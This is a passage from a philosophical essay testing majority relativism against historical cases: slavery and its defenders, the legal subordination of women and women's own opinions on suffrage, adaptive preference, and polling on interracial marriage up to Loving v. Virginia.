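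### Anderson on power and moral judgment

Anderson offers an explanation of why the people with a say got slavery wrong. She starts from the contractualist view that right principles are those everyone could will together. She thinks no philosopher can work out alone what everyone could accept, because that is partly a question about other people. The powerful are especially badly placed to answer it. If they can impose their wishes without answering to anyone, they easily confuse what they want with what is right, and they may do so sincerely.

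Her examples include opponents of slavery. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet held that slavery violated human rights, yet he wanted to end it over several decades because he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also wanted equal rights for women, but without delay. William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign in Parliament, is a similar case. Cugoano had demanded freedom for the enslaved in 1787, but in 1807, the year Britain banned the slave trade, Wilberforce described them as "as yet incapable" of enjoying it, as quoted by the Acton Institute.

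Anderson doubts that argument alone can correct this kind of bias, because the people who have it also judge the arguments. She thinks it is corrected by contention, which is organised resistance that includes the people a rule wrongs. Boycotts, petitions, escapes and revolts make it harder for the powerful to carry on as before, so they have to listen. Resistance also shows them facts they had denied. When enslaved people organise an army against slavery, it is hard to keep believing that they are content in it or unfit for freedom.

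The process continued after abolition. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people fought over the terms of paid work. Freed people refused long hours on the plantations because they wanted to grow their own food and have no master. Former owners and many white abolitionists took this refusal as laziness, though whites who wanted independence for themselves meant the same thing by it. Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people won more freedom than the arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

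Anderson describes the change of mind most fully in the case of Britain. Campaigners formed a national society against the slave trade in 1787. They published testimony, organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar and gathered huge numbers of signatures. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) dates Britain's abolition of the trade to 1807 and its abolition of slavery itself to 1833. Anderson's example of an individual conversion is John Newton, a slave ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells it, Newton had no scruples about the trade for years and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionists began to challenge it.

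Tam thinks Anderson has misread the British case. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and the people enslaved in the colonies could not take part as equals. Enslaved people had also resisted slavery in every period, so their resistance can't by itself explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807. The historian Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains the timing by the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the right circumstances. Tam adds that Newton may have changed his mind before the campaign began. She argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong but put up with the trade as a necessary evil, until campaigners persuaded them that it disgraced the nation.

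Tam is right about who ran the campaign, and this is a serious problem for Anderson's explanation of the law of 1807. It is less of a problem for the law of 1833, which Parliament passed soon after an uprising by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica. Tam's claim about what the British public already knew is harder to establish. Part of her evidence is that defenders of the trade in Parliament talked about money and avoided questions of justice. But that was during the campaign, and they may have avoided those questions because the abolitionists were winning on them. If she is right, Britons before 1787 accepted slavery without approving of it, like Williams's Greeks, so Britain is not a counterexample to majority relativism either.

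Anderson also draws a very general conclusion from a narrow set of cases. She holds that the powerful won't really listen to the claims of people with less power until they can no longer routinely enforce their own wishes. Her evidence covers several countries and includes the American civil rights movement, but nearly all of it concerns slavery and its aftermath, and it comes from struggles that succeeded. To know whether resistance reliably corrects moral bias, one would also have to look at the many revolts that changed nobody's mind, and at reforms that came about without revolt.

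Organised resistance can also come from the side that is wrong. The white South Carolinians who registered to vote in 1867 so that they could abstain were organised and determined, and they had just lost power. Anderson can correctly say that they were defending a privilege, not protesting against a wrong. But one has to know already that slavery and white rule were wrong to say this, so resistance alone can't be the test of who has been wronged.

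The last difficulty is that animals, infants and people not yet born cannot protest. Animal Charity Evaluators compares campaigns for animals with British abolition and describes the animals as individuals unable to advocate for themselves. If only resistance by the wronged can correct the bias of the powerful, nothing could correct it in these cases. Yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it abolished slavery. Anderson's account is more plausible as the claim that judgments about people who can speak are less reliable when made without hearing from them, but this gives no method for judging what humans owe to animals.

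## Slavery in the American republic: a practice judged by its own declared principles

A society's written principles, as well as the number of people who hold a view, can show what it agrees on. A defender of agreement can argue that white Americans fundamentally agreed on the principles they wrote down, not on the habit of owning people, so their deeper agreement was right and only their practice was wrong. Slavery would then resemble the grammatical mistakes that Kagan allows for, except that a large part of a society made this one together. If every past consensus error was an inconsistency of this kind, the constitutive view survives them all, because each was already an error by the standards of the people who made it.

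The United States is probably the best case for this claim. The Declaration of Independence of 1776 states that "all men are created equal" and have inalienable rights, including liberty. At the time, colonists held slaves in all thirteen colonies. The Constitution, drafted in 1787, let states import slaves until 1808 and required them to return people who had escaped slavery in another state.

### Douglass in Rochester

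Abolitionists relied heavily on internal criticism, which judges a practice by principles its defenders already profess. The Boston petitioners and David Walker had used the Declaration to argue against slavery. The most famous example is *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, a speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. He gave it on 5 July 1852 to five or six hundred people in Rochester, New York, after a minister had read the Declaration aloud.

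Douglass praised the signers as brave men and then told his listeners that the holiday was "yours, not mine". He refused to argue that slavery was wrong, because he thought Americans had already granted everything the argument needed. His reasoning involves three beliefs:

1. All men have a right to liberty.
2. Black Americans are men, in the sense that matters for the first belief.
3. Americans may rightly hold Black people as slaves.

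Nobody can consistently hold all three beliefs. Douglass said Americans had declared the first and Southern lawmakers had conceded the second. By his count, Virginia could execute a Black man for 72 crimes but a white man for only two, which makes sense only if legislators thought slaves were responsible for what they did. Southern states also punished anyone who taught a slave to read, and nobody passes such laws about cattle. So Americans had to give up the third belief.

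Douglass found the same conflict throughout American life. The government treated the African slave trade as piracy and patrolled the African coast to stop it, yet marching slaves from the Potomac to New Orleans for sale was considered a respectable business. Americans gave banquets for refugees from European tyranny while hunting people who had escaped slavery, and under the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 the accused could not testify. Douglass also cited Thomas Jefferson, the slaveholder who drafted the Declaration. Jefferson had marvelled in a 1786 letter that a man could face death for his own liberty and then inflict on "his fellow men" a bondage far worse than the one he had rebelled against.

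The Rochester audience applauded Douglass, but the local Ladies' Anti-Slavery Society had invited him, so the applause is little evidence that internal criticism persuades slaveholders. Besides appealing to the principles Americans professed, Douglass condemned slavery in the name of humanity and said he would prefer atheism to the Christianity of proslavery ministers. He presumably would have thought slavery wrong even if nobody had written the Declaration.

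The Constitution was a problem for Douglass because Americans professed that too. He called it a "glorious liberty document" and pointed out that the word "slave" appears nowhere in it. He asked what people would think of a deed that was meant to give Rochester a tract of land but never mentioned land. The argument is clever, but the clauses on imports and fugitives protected slavery without using the word. More accurately, Americans had formally agreed both to equality and to a bargain with slaveholders, and we cannot tell from the conflict between these agreements which was deeper.

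### Taney's reading and Lincoln's

In 1857, the U.S. Supreme Court resolved the conflict in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* by interpreting the first belief narrowly. Dred Scott had sued for his family's freedom after his owner took him to live where slavery was banned and then back to Missouri. The court held that the descendants of African slaves could not be U.S. citizens, so Scott had no right to sue in a federal court.

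Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that the Declaration's words "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he argued that if the signers had meant that, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. Because he thought them great men, incapable of such inconsistency, he concluded that they must have meant something narrower. Five years earlier, Douglass had used almost the same phrase, "flagrantly inconsistent", to argue that the practice should change.

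Taney wrote that it was not the court's job to decide whether slavery was just, so strictly speaking he was making a historical claim about what the signers meant. His history was poor, because he said that no one at the time had thought of disputing that white people could justly enslave Black people, when the Germantown settlers had disputed it in 1688 and the Boston petitioners in 1777. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men could vote in at least five states when the Constitution was adopted. In 1778, when South Carolina's delegates moved to limit the privileges of citizenship under the Articles of Confederation to white people, eight states voted against the motion and two voted for it. Taney also claimed that the signers, as great men, were incapable of inconsistency, but Jefferson's letter reads like an admission of it.

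Abraham Lincoln, in his *Speech at Springfield, Illinois* of June 1857, answered both Taney and Senator Stephen Douglas. Douglas had said that the signers of the Declaration meant only that British subjects in America were equal to British subjects in Britain. Lincoln replied that this left out the French and the Germans. Against Taney, he argued that the signers had not made all white people equal to one another, so their failure to free the slaves did not show whom they meant to include. He thought they meant that all men were equal in certain rights, not in intellect or social capacity. In his view, they declared the right so that enforcement could follow as circumstances allowed, and meant it as a "standard maxim for free society" that people would keep approaching even if they never fully reached it.

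Lincoln's reading fits the words much better than Taney's. It also explains how someone could sincerely accept the principle before carrying it out. But a principle with no deadline can coexist with slavery for a very long time, and Lincoln said that conditions for Black Americans had got worse since the Revolution. New Jersey and North Carolina had taken the vote away from free Black men, and New York had restricted it. In the same speech, Lincoln favoured separating the races by sending Black Americans to Africa. The signers probably had no single view of whom their sentence covered, and even people who agreed that it covered everyone disagreed about what it required.

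### Stephens gives up equality

Some defenders of slavery did not dispute the first belief but denied the second, saying that Black people lacked the capacities that made men fit for liberty. This claim is partly factual, and evidence can refute it. Douglass listed Black lawyers, doctors, editors and teachers, and said it was astonishing that anyone still asked them to prove they were men.

Alexander Stephens was vice president of the Confederacy, the new government of the seceding slave states, when he gave his *Corner Stone Speech* in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1861. According to a newspaper reporter, who warned that his account was only a sketch, Stephens said that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery wrong in principle. He said they were mistaken because they assumed that the races were equal. He granted that the abolitionists reasoned correctly from that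 assumption, since Black people would be entitled to equal rights if they were equal to white people. But he claimed that their inequality was a newly discovered truth, and compared it to the discoveries of Galileo and of William Harvey, who described the circulation of the blood.

Even if Stephens had been right about the facts, that would not have justified slavery. Lincoln believed that a Black woman was not his equal in some respects, but he said she had the same right as anyone to eat the bread she earned. To justify slavery, Stephens also needed a moral principle, such as "superior people may own inferior ones". Yet he did not apply such a principle among white people. He said that all of them, "high or low, rich or poor", were equal before the law, and that governments which made serfs of their own race violated the laws of nature. He had replaced the equality of all men with the equality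 of white men, and he acknowledged this when he said the Confederacy was founded on "exactly the opposite idea" to the one the earlier statesmen had held.

Stephens and Taney defended slavery with incompatible histories. Taney claimed that the founders never doubted that Black people could justly be enslaved, while Stephens said that most of them thought slavery was wrong. Stephens's version deserves some weight because it admits that most founders agreed with his opponents, though he also wanted to present the Confederacy as the first government of its kind.

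Stephens's conclusion was monstrous, but he had removed the contradiction between slavery and equality by rejecting equality, where Douglass rejected slavery. An inconsistency shows that a person has to give up one of their beliefs, but it doesn't show which one.

This is a problem for anyone who says that Americans' deeper agreement was on equality. The obvious test of which commitment is deeper is which one people keep when they have to choose, and the Confederates chose slavery. Stephens also said that his "truth" had not been generally admitted twenty years earlier. If a society's current principles make its practices right, then slavery in Savannah might have been wrong in 1776 but no longer wrong in 1861, because white Georgians had changed their principles to suit it.

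### Why equality was the belief to keep

A critic of Stephens could start with what people lose by giving up the principle of equality, as Lincoln did against Douglas. Lincoln said that if the Declaration promised only the rights of British subjects, it gave Americans no protection against a king and lords of their own. People who cared about their own liberty therefore had a reason to keep the principle broad. This argument works against Douglas but much less well against Stephens, who kept equality for everyone in his audience whose opinion he cared about.

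The critic could also ask how each belief came to be widely held. In *Public Reason and Abolitionist Dissent*, the legal scholar David Richards (1994) describes how mobs attacked early abolitionists and murdered one, Elijah Lovejoy, while governments restricted abolitionists' speech. He compares this with religious persecution. In both cases, people with power used their own opinion to judge which views and which people were reasonable, then kept those they excluded from showing that the opinion was false.

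Slaveholders kept enslaved people from learning to read, and could then point to their ignorance. William Ellery Channing, a Boston minister whose writings Richards discusses, noticed that people took the docility of slaves as proof that they had no rights, when slavery had kept them from knowing they had any. A belief in Black inferiority formed under such conditions is poor evidence that the belief was true.

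That gives someone a good reason to reject Stephens's factual claim, but it doesn't show that people have a right to liberty. Channing argued for that right on the grounds that all human beings share a rational nature and a conscience, so nobody may treat another person merely as a tool. One can dispute his argument, but it is at least the kind the critic needs, because it explains why differences in race or talent don't matter to whether someone may be owned.

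None of these reasons is that Americans agreed on equality. Whoever uses the second or third is saying that equality was better supported than slavery, or simply true, and would have been so in a country that had never declared it. Nobody can say this who relies only on what people actually agreed. (Some constructivists do make coherence among a person's beliefs part of their standard, but Stephens shows that they need to say which beliefs the person starts with.)

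### Progress from within

The case for the inconsistency view is still stronger than Stephens makes it look. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, holds that people improve their moral beliefs by deepening their grasp of concepts they already have, and improve their practices by acting on that deeper understanding. This fits her view that slaveholding cultures could have known better. It also explains how reformers persuade people. Listeners would not understand a critic who used an entirely new moral concept, but Douglass could rely on a word like "liberty" that his audience already cared about.

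On this account, Lincoln and Douglass understood equality better than Taney did, and people who later rejected Lincoln's plans for separation understood it better than Lincoln. Stephens did not deepen anyone's grasp of equality, so he is no counterexample. But according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), Moody-Adams also thinks progress is always local, meaning that it can only be judged relative to a standard such as freedom or equality. Stephens had a standard too, and he expected the whole civilised world to come to accept it. Moody-Adams can explain what progress towards equality consists of, but persuading someone who doubts that equality is the right standard would take a further argument.

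Whether moral beliefs changed before practices did is also open to dispute. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges her idea that progress in practice puts earlier moral insights into effect. Taney offered a possible example when he said that Northern states had given up slavery because it was unprofitable there, not because anyone had changed their mind about Black people. He had an obvious motive to say so, and the petitions are evidence that moral argument played some part. But if he was even partly right, some Northerners stopped holding slaves before their opinion of Black people improved, if it ever did.

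Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, favours the "connected critic", who, as a review essay in Logos puts it, speaks as a member of a community. This critic is supposed to stand only slightly apart from the community. A book description at Schweitzer Online gives as examples the biblical prophet Amos and John Locke, who defended religious toleration as a consequence of Protestant theology. Lenin is the contrast, because he judged Russia by a standard worked out for other places.

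Douglass was neither fully an insider nor fully an outsider. He called his listeners "fellow citizens", used their scriptures and said that he did not despair of the country. But he also spoke of "your fathers" and of an "immeasurable distance between us". He appealed to his listeners' principles without being protected by them, and he thought this position let him see more clearly how his listeners applied them. People wronged by a community often have to appeal to its principles without being full members of it.

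Internal criticism works well where people have declared a general principle and then made an exception for themselves, as with American slavery and religious persecution by Christians. Richards notes that the French Protestant writer Pierre Bayle attacked such persecution as a misreading of Christianity's own values. Internal criticism works less well where people lack a concept for the wrong. Even then, a reformer can explain a new concept in familiar terms, though people who learn it are doing more than understanding an old concept better.

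The hard case is a society whose members both profess inequality and practise it. Richards describes societies that fixed each person's role and duties at birth, an arrangement that seemed so natural that rulers hardly needed force to maintain it. A critic in such a society could not appeal to a declaration of equality. Aristotle's theory of slavery came close to such a hierarchy, although he admitted that actual slavery did not always match his theory. If past moral errors are only inconsistencies between principles and practices, a society could avoid error by making its principles as bad as its practices.

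Defenders of internal criticism can reply that most hierarchies promise something to the people at the bottom. Aristotle said that slavery benefited the natural slave, and Stephens said that it was best for "the inferior race" too. A critic can answer that people whom owners whipped and sold away from their children did not benefit. But this objection faults owners only for breaking a promise, so it would not apply to a master who fed his slaves well and kept their families together, even though he still owned them.

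## The subordination of women: agreement among the subordinated

If enslaved people are counted as members of society, slavery probably lacked majority support in South Carolina and Mississippi. The legal subordination of women is a harder case for defenders of agreement who hope that no society, with everyone counted, has ever agreed on a grave wrong. Women were about half of every society that practised it, and many accepted it or even campaigned to keep it.

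Under English common law, a wife lost her separate legal identity, a condition called *coverture*. The judge William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard guide to that law, wrote that marriage suspended the woman's "very being or legal existence". Her husband controlled her wages and movable goods, and she generally could not make a contract or sue in her own name. American legal writers copied whole sections of Blackstone, according to the National Constitution Center, and his version of coverture passed from their books into state law. The historian Beard (1946), in *Woman as a Force in History*, describes how strongly his account shaped American ideas about women's legal subjection. (She thought it was incomplete, because courts of equity let some wives keep property of their own.)

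In a passage reprinted by the New-York Historical Society, Blackstone added that most of a wife's legal disabilities were for her "protection and benefit". The Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) cites a Massachusetts newspaper that listed some of the benefits in 1895. For example, the law excused a wife who committed a misdemeanour in front of her husband, on the presumption that he had forced her. This helped her in court, but the presumption made sense only if husbands had great power over their wives.

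Men gave a similar reason for denying women the vote, saying that the head of a household voted for everyone in it. But widows and unmarried women, who had no husband to vote for them, could not vote either.

### Astell, Wollstonecraft and Seneca Falls

Women objected in print long before anyone surveyed their opinions. The English writer Mary Astell published *Some Reflections upon Marriage* in 1700, and in a preface of 1706 she asked how all women could be "born slaves" if all men were born free. She was criticizing men who rejected a king's absolute power over his subjects but accepted a husband's over his wife. Astell was a royalist, though, who thought a wife owed obedience to the husband she had chosen, and she advised women to choose very carefully.

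Mary Wollstonecraft went further in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). She addressed the book to the French politician Talleyrand, who had proposed a mainly domestic education for girls, and argued that much of what men called female nature was the result of upbringing. A girl learns that beauty gives her power, so her mind, "roaming round its gilt cage, only seeks to adorn its prison". Wollstonecraft therefore expected many women to be content, and did not think their contentment counted against her argument.

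In July 1848, about 300 people met at Seneca Falls, New York, and 68 women and 32 men signed a Declaration of Sentiments. It rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal". The signers protested against coverture and women's exclusion from the vote. The resolution demanding the vote was the only one that did not pass unanimously, although Frederick Douglass spoke for it. The signers also accused man of trying to make woman "willing to lead a dependent and abject life", so they blamed men both for women's position and for women's acceptance of it.

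Dissent is on record from 1700 onwards, so English and American women did not all agree that their subordination was right. A majority may still have thought so.

### Women who opposed the vote

In 1882, thirteen women from wealthy Boston families formed a committee to oppose giving women the vote in town elections. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, the committee grew into one of the most influential anti-suffrage organisations in the United States. *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (Bernbaum, 1916) collects arguments by its campaigners. The organisation's president, Katharine Balch, gave the membership as 36,761 and said it included doctors, lawyers, cooks and housemaids.

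These women did not think they were arguing for their own inferiority. They saw voting as a duty, and thought women already had enough duties that nobody else could do. Some believed that women had more influence through charities and civic work than they would have through the ballot. Alice George, a Wellesley graduate, wrote that women "are not a class, they are a sex", meaning that women shared the interests of the men in their social group, who could represent them. Uglier motives included fear of the votes of immigrant, working-class and non-white women. The National Park Service notes that some Black women objected because they expected racism to keep the vote from them anyway.

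In *Woman and the Ballot* (1896), the journalist Tweedy replied to the idea that men represented their households. She said the demand for suffrage would look different if every man felt bound in conscience to let the women of his household speak through his vote.

Anti-suffrage campaigners also appealed to agreement. The leaflet *No woman suffrage vote* (Lewis Suffrage Collection, about 1895–1900) asserts that women will not get the vote until most women want it. But a woman who doesn't want to vote can abstain, and her preference is no obvious reason to stop other women from voting. Bernbaum answered that if many people could vote but didn't, elections would be left to party bosses. That is a serious argument, but it is about the effects of suffrage, and it would be equally good or bad if every woman in Massachusetts wanted the vote.

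### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

In November 1895, Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum, open to both sexes, on whether it was "expedient" to let women vote in town and city elections. Men voted against it by 186,976 to 86,970. Women voted for it by 22,204 to 861, or 96% in favour, but only about 4% of the 575,000 or more eligible women took part. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* records the combined count, in which 37% voted yes.

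Both sides claimed that women agreed with them. The anti-suffragists had urged women not to vote and announced beforehand that silence would mean "opposition or indifference". A woman who opposed suffrage but ignored this advice had to register as a voter to vote against it. Some suffragists also wanted a boycott, because the result would not be binding.

The low turnout shows that few women cared enough about a non-binding ballot to register for it, so it is hard to believe that most women in Massachusetts were demanding the vote. But it doesn't show that most were against it. If 49% of the women who stayed away were in favour, so were most women in the state, but if 52% of them were against, most women were against.

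A later study of people who did not vote in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election suggests that women stayed home for mixed reasons. According to the Pew Research Center, about a third of the women in the study gave indifference as their main reason. Others did not believe in women voting. Still others had husbands who objected, so their absence is evidence of their husbands' opinions.

Bernbaum nevertheless counted indifference as disbelief in suffrage, and concluded that at least 90% of Massachusetts women agreed with him. One could use the same method to count every woman who had not joined Balch's association as a suffragist, and the association would then represent fewer than 7% of the state's women.

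### Switzerland asks women, then men

Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Before then, several Swiss cities and cantons (states) asked women whether they wanted the vote. The Canton of Geneva reports that a polling firm surveyed 2,000 women in French- and German-speaking Switzerland in 1951, and most said they would vote against women's suffrage. A year later, Geneva officially consulted its women, who voted in favour by 35,972 to 6,436.

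Zurich surveyed women more cheaply. In August 1955, officials taking a business census left anonymous forms for the Swiss women over twenty in each household, and 132,904 women replied. Zürcher Statistische Nachrichten's *Zürcher Frauenbefragung 1955* (1955) reports these results and those of a similar vote in Basel.

| Women asked | Share who answered | Opinion of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
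| Massachusetts, 1895 | 4% | 96% for, 4% against |
| Geneva, 1952 | 58% | 85% for, 15% against |
| Basel, 1954 | 59% | 73% for, 27% against |
| Zurich, 1955 | 84% | 40% for the full vote, 40% for a limited vote, 19% against any vote |

In the Zurich survey, 55% of the women who replied said no when asked whether they wanted the full vote that men had. But four-fifths of the women wanted at least a limited vote, which would have covered only schools, churches and welfare, so the city's statisticians took the result as a clear statement in favour of women's suffrage.

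In Geneva, by contrast, the yes votes came to 49.6% of all the women entitled to take part, so if even 1% of those who stayed away were in favour, a majority of Geneva's women wanted the vote.

In February 1959, Swiss men voted on women's suffrage in national elections, and 66.9% of them rejected it. Bundesamt für Statistik's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten* shows that 60.0% of men voted yes in Geneva and 36.2% in the canton of Zurich. Combining the men's votes with the women's gives only a rough estimate, because the questions and dates differed and the Zurich survey covered only the city. Still, a majority of men and women together almost certainly supported equal voting rights in Geneva in the 1950s, and a majority in Zurich probably did not. Majority relativism then implies that excluding women from the full vote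 was wrong in Geneva and right in Zurich, even when women's views are counted.

Swiss men approved women's suffrage in national elections in February 1971, with 65.7% in favor, according to the Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). Cantons could still exclude women from their own elections. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, where only 4.9% of men had voted for women's suffrage in 1959, the men's open-air assembly rejected it again in 1990. Women and men from the canton sued, and on 27 November 1990 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that women could vote there immediately.

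The court relied on an equality clause that Swiss voters had added to the constitution in 1981, and held that judges should read laws in keeping with present conditions and views. According to legalanthology.ch's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*, the court had rejected a complaint from 1,414 women in the 1950s on the ground that any change was up to the democratic process, in which only men could then take part. By 1990 the national electorate included women, and its decision prevailed over that of the men in one canton. A relativist again has to say which group was the relevant society.

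### Wives who earned money

American polls on married women's work are harder still for anyone who hopes that counting women will solve the problem. In 1936 Gallup, the polling organisation, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". It reports that 18% approved and 72% disapproved. (*Gallups galore*, which reprints results from Gallup's collected volumes, gives 82% against, with nobody undecided.)

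Gallup's early samples were heavily male, relatively well off and overwhelmingly white, according to the Pew Research Center (2010), so the exact percentages are unreliable. But sampling more women would not have changed the result much. PBS's *Women at Work* reports that overwhelming majorities of both men and women said no in 1936. When Gallup asked again in 1938, 78% disapproved, with little difference between men and women.

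Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* notes that George Gallup suggested the Depression had lowered approval of married women working. Jobs were scarce, and people may have thought a second wage in one household unfair to families that had none. That can't be the whole explanation, since in 1945, after the Depression had ended, only 20% of women and 16% of men approved. By 1969 approval had reached 55%, and YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* puts it at 88%.

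In the 1930s, most American women apparently shared a judgment that most Americans now reject. A majority relativist who counts everyone's views still has to say that judgment was correct at the time.

### Mill on consent

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined an opponent who says that men's rule over women differs from other kinds of domination because women accept it voluntarily.

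Mill first replied that many women did not accept their subordination. Women had protested in writing for as long as they had been able to publish, and in 1866 he had presented Parliament with a petition for women's suffrage signed by about 1,500 of them. He added that nobody could know how many more would protest if they had not been brought up to repress the wish. People under a long-established power also tend to complain of its abuse before they complain of the power itself. He thought women often complained of cruel husbands, and would have done so more often if they did not have to go on living with the men they accused.

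In his other reply, Mill explains why many women did accept their position. A slaveholder mostly needs obedience, but men also wanted affection, "not a forced slave but a willing one". So they used education to teach girls from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. Because a woman depended on her husband for nearly everything, including her social position, pleasing men became the main aim of her education. The law left her little alternative to marriage, a situation he called "Hobson's choice", meaning this or nothing.

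The first reply is weak as a claim about numbers, since 1,500 signatures are little evidence of what millions of women thought. The second is much stronger, but it may seem to discredit dissent as well as approval. If upbringing explains why women approve, perhaps something in the dissenters' lives explains why they don't, in which case neither opinion would be evidence of anything.

A woman's approval of her husband's authority may be weaker evidence than her dissent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of women would approve of this authority if it were just, and that 90% would approve even if it were unjust, because of how their parents had raised them. One woman's approval then favours "just" over "unjust" by only 99 to 90, while one woman's dissent favours "unjust" by 10 to 1. Collecting thousands of approvals adds little, because women with the same upbringing are not independent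 witnesses. But the argument requires that women's opinions still depend partly on whether the authority is just. If 90% would approve either way, neither approval nor dissent would be evidence.

### Adaptive preference

Later writers used the term **adaptive preference** for what Wollstonecraft and Mill had described. An adaptive preference is a preference or belief, such as acceptance of a subordinate place, that is shaped by the limits of a person's situation.

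The philosopher Jon Elster analysed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes its mind without choosing to or knowing it, which relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it after moving back to the city, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them.

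The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and to women's lives. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, though widows in India tended to be worse off. Sen concluded that deprived people may report contentment because they have learned to expect little, so a policy that relies on what they say will leave them deprived.

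Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti disliked the abuse but thought it was part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum therefore bases justice on a list of things every person should be able to do, such as take part in politics and hold property, rather than on what people want. She would not overrule a woman who had these opportunities and still chose a traditional life.

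An obvious objection is that critics can use this idea to dismiss any view they dislike, by claiming that women who disagree with them have adapted while those who agree have thought for themselves. Bernbaum made this objection in 1916, writing that suffragists called indifferent women "unenlightened" and that people took this as "an insult rather than an explanation". The philosopher Uma Narayan makes a more careful version of it in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). She argues that women who follow restrictive customs often know very well what they lose by it, and comply because they get something worthwhile in return. On her account, they are bargaining under bad conditions, and outsiders who treat them as dupes misunderstand them.

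The objection is right about careless uses of the idea of adaptive preference. A critic who says that a preference is adaptive is making a claim about its causes, and needs evidence other than the preference itself. The critic can ask whether the woman knew of alternatives, what would have happened to her if she had refused, and whether she would have thought differently with more options. None of these questions requires first deciding whether her opinion is correct.

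They also give different results for different women. Vasanti had few ways to leave. The women who led the Boston campaign had money and education, and had heard the arguments for suffrage. Their opinion was probably not adaptive, and came at least partly from their interest in keeping poorer women from voting. The idea also fits modern women with traditional preferences less well. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 53% of American women said they would rather stay at home than have a job. Childcare costs and poor jobs may have influenced some of them, but the law was not keeping them at home.

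Elster's test of adding options can show that an opinion follows circumstances, but not which circumstances produce the better opinion. Americans came to approve of working wives as more wives took jobs. Their earlier disapproval may therefore have been an adaptation to their surroundings, but their later approval may have been one too.

### Conditions on how people agree

Anyone who thinks that agreement makes things right has to add conditions on how people reach it, or else say that most American wives who earned money in 1936 were wrong to do so. For example, only the agreement of people who know the alternatives and can refuse without punishment might count. This is a modest step towards idealised agreement, and it means that a poll alone no longer settles what is right. Constructivists idealise agreement much further.

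The conditions need a justification, as the rule about who counts did. Under coverture, many people thought a husband was entitled to correct his wife, so a vote held under the old conditions might have rejected a ban on punishing wives who disagreed.

Agreement may not make something right even when the people who agree are informed and free. The Boston leaders would have passed most tests of both, and they still wanted to keep the vote from their housemaids. If enough women like them had agreed, a rule that counts free and informed opinions would have gone against any housemaid who wanted to vote. When opponents of women's suffrage in Switzerland said that most women were not interested, suffragists replied that the vote was a right and that women should have it even if only a minority asked for it.

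## Interracial marriage and forced sterilisation: majorities recorded in polls

Most women in Massachusetts gave no opinion on their right to vote in 1895, and both sides counted their silence as support. Opinion on marriage between Black and white Americans is better documented, because Gallup has asked adults about it since 1958. The question also suits majority relativism unusually well because Gallup asks whether people "approve or disapprove". Williams's objection about the Greeks, that they accepted a practice without approving of it, therefore does not apply.

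Gallup's *Race Relations* gives the whole series, including these polls:

| Poll | Marriage between | Approve | Disapprove | White adults approving | Black adults approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | "White and Colored people" | 4% | 94% | 4% | not reported |
| 1968 | "Whites and non-Whites" | 20% | 73% | 17% | 56% |
| 1978 | "Whites and non-Whites" | 36% | 54% | 33% | 66% |
| 1983 | Black and white people | 43% | 50% | 38% | 71% |
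| 1991 | Black and white people | 48% | 42% | 44% | 70% |
| 1994 | Black and white people | 48% | 37% | 45% | 68% |
| 1997 | Black and white people | 64% | 27% | 61% | 77% |
| 2013 | Black and white people | 87% | 11% | 84% | 96% |
| 2021 | Black and white people | 94% | 4% | 93% | not reported |

The 1958 figures for white adults and for all adults are identical, so the sample probably included very few Black people. But Black Americans were only about a tenth of the population, so even if all of them had approved of interracial marriage, more than 80% of American adults would still have disapproved. Counting the people wronged by a practice may have removed the majority for slavery in South Carolina, but it makes little difference to the majority against interracial marriage.

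### The Lovings' marriage

In June 1958, three months before Gallup's first poll on interracial marriage, Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, married in Washington, D.C. They went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a crime. They pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced them to a year in jail, which he suspended for 25 years on condition that they leave the state and not return together. He wrote that God had put the races on separate continents and "did not intend for the races to mix".

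The couple's appeal reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). Virginia was one of 16 states that still banned interracial marriage, after 14 others had repealed their bans in the previous 15 years. Its lawyers argued that the law treated the races equally because it punished both spouses alike. They also argued that the Court should defer to the state legislature because the scientific evidence about interracial marriage was in doubt. The justices rejected both arguments on 12 June and ended the bans nationwide. They pointed out that Virginia banned only interracial marriages that involved a white person, and concluded that the law's purpose was to maintain white supremacy.

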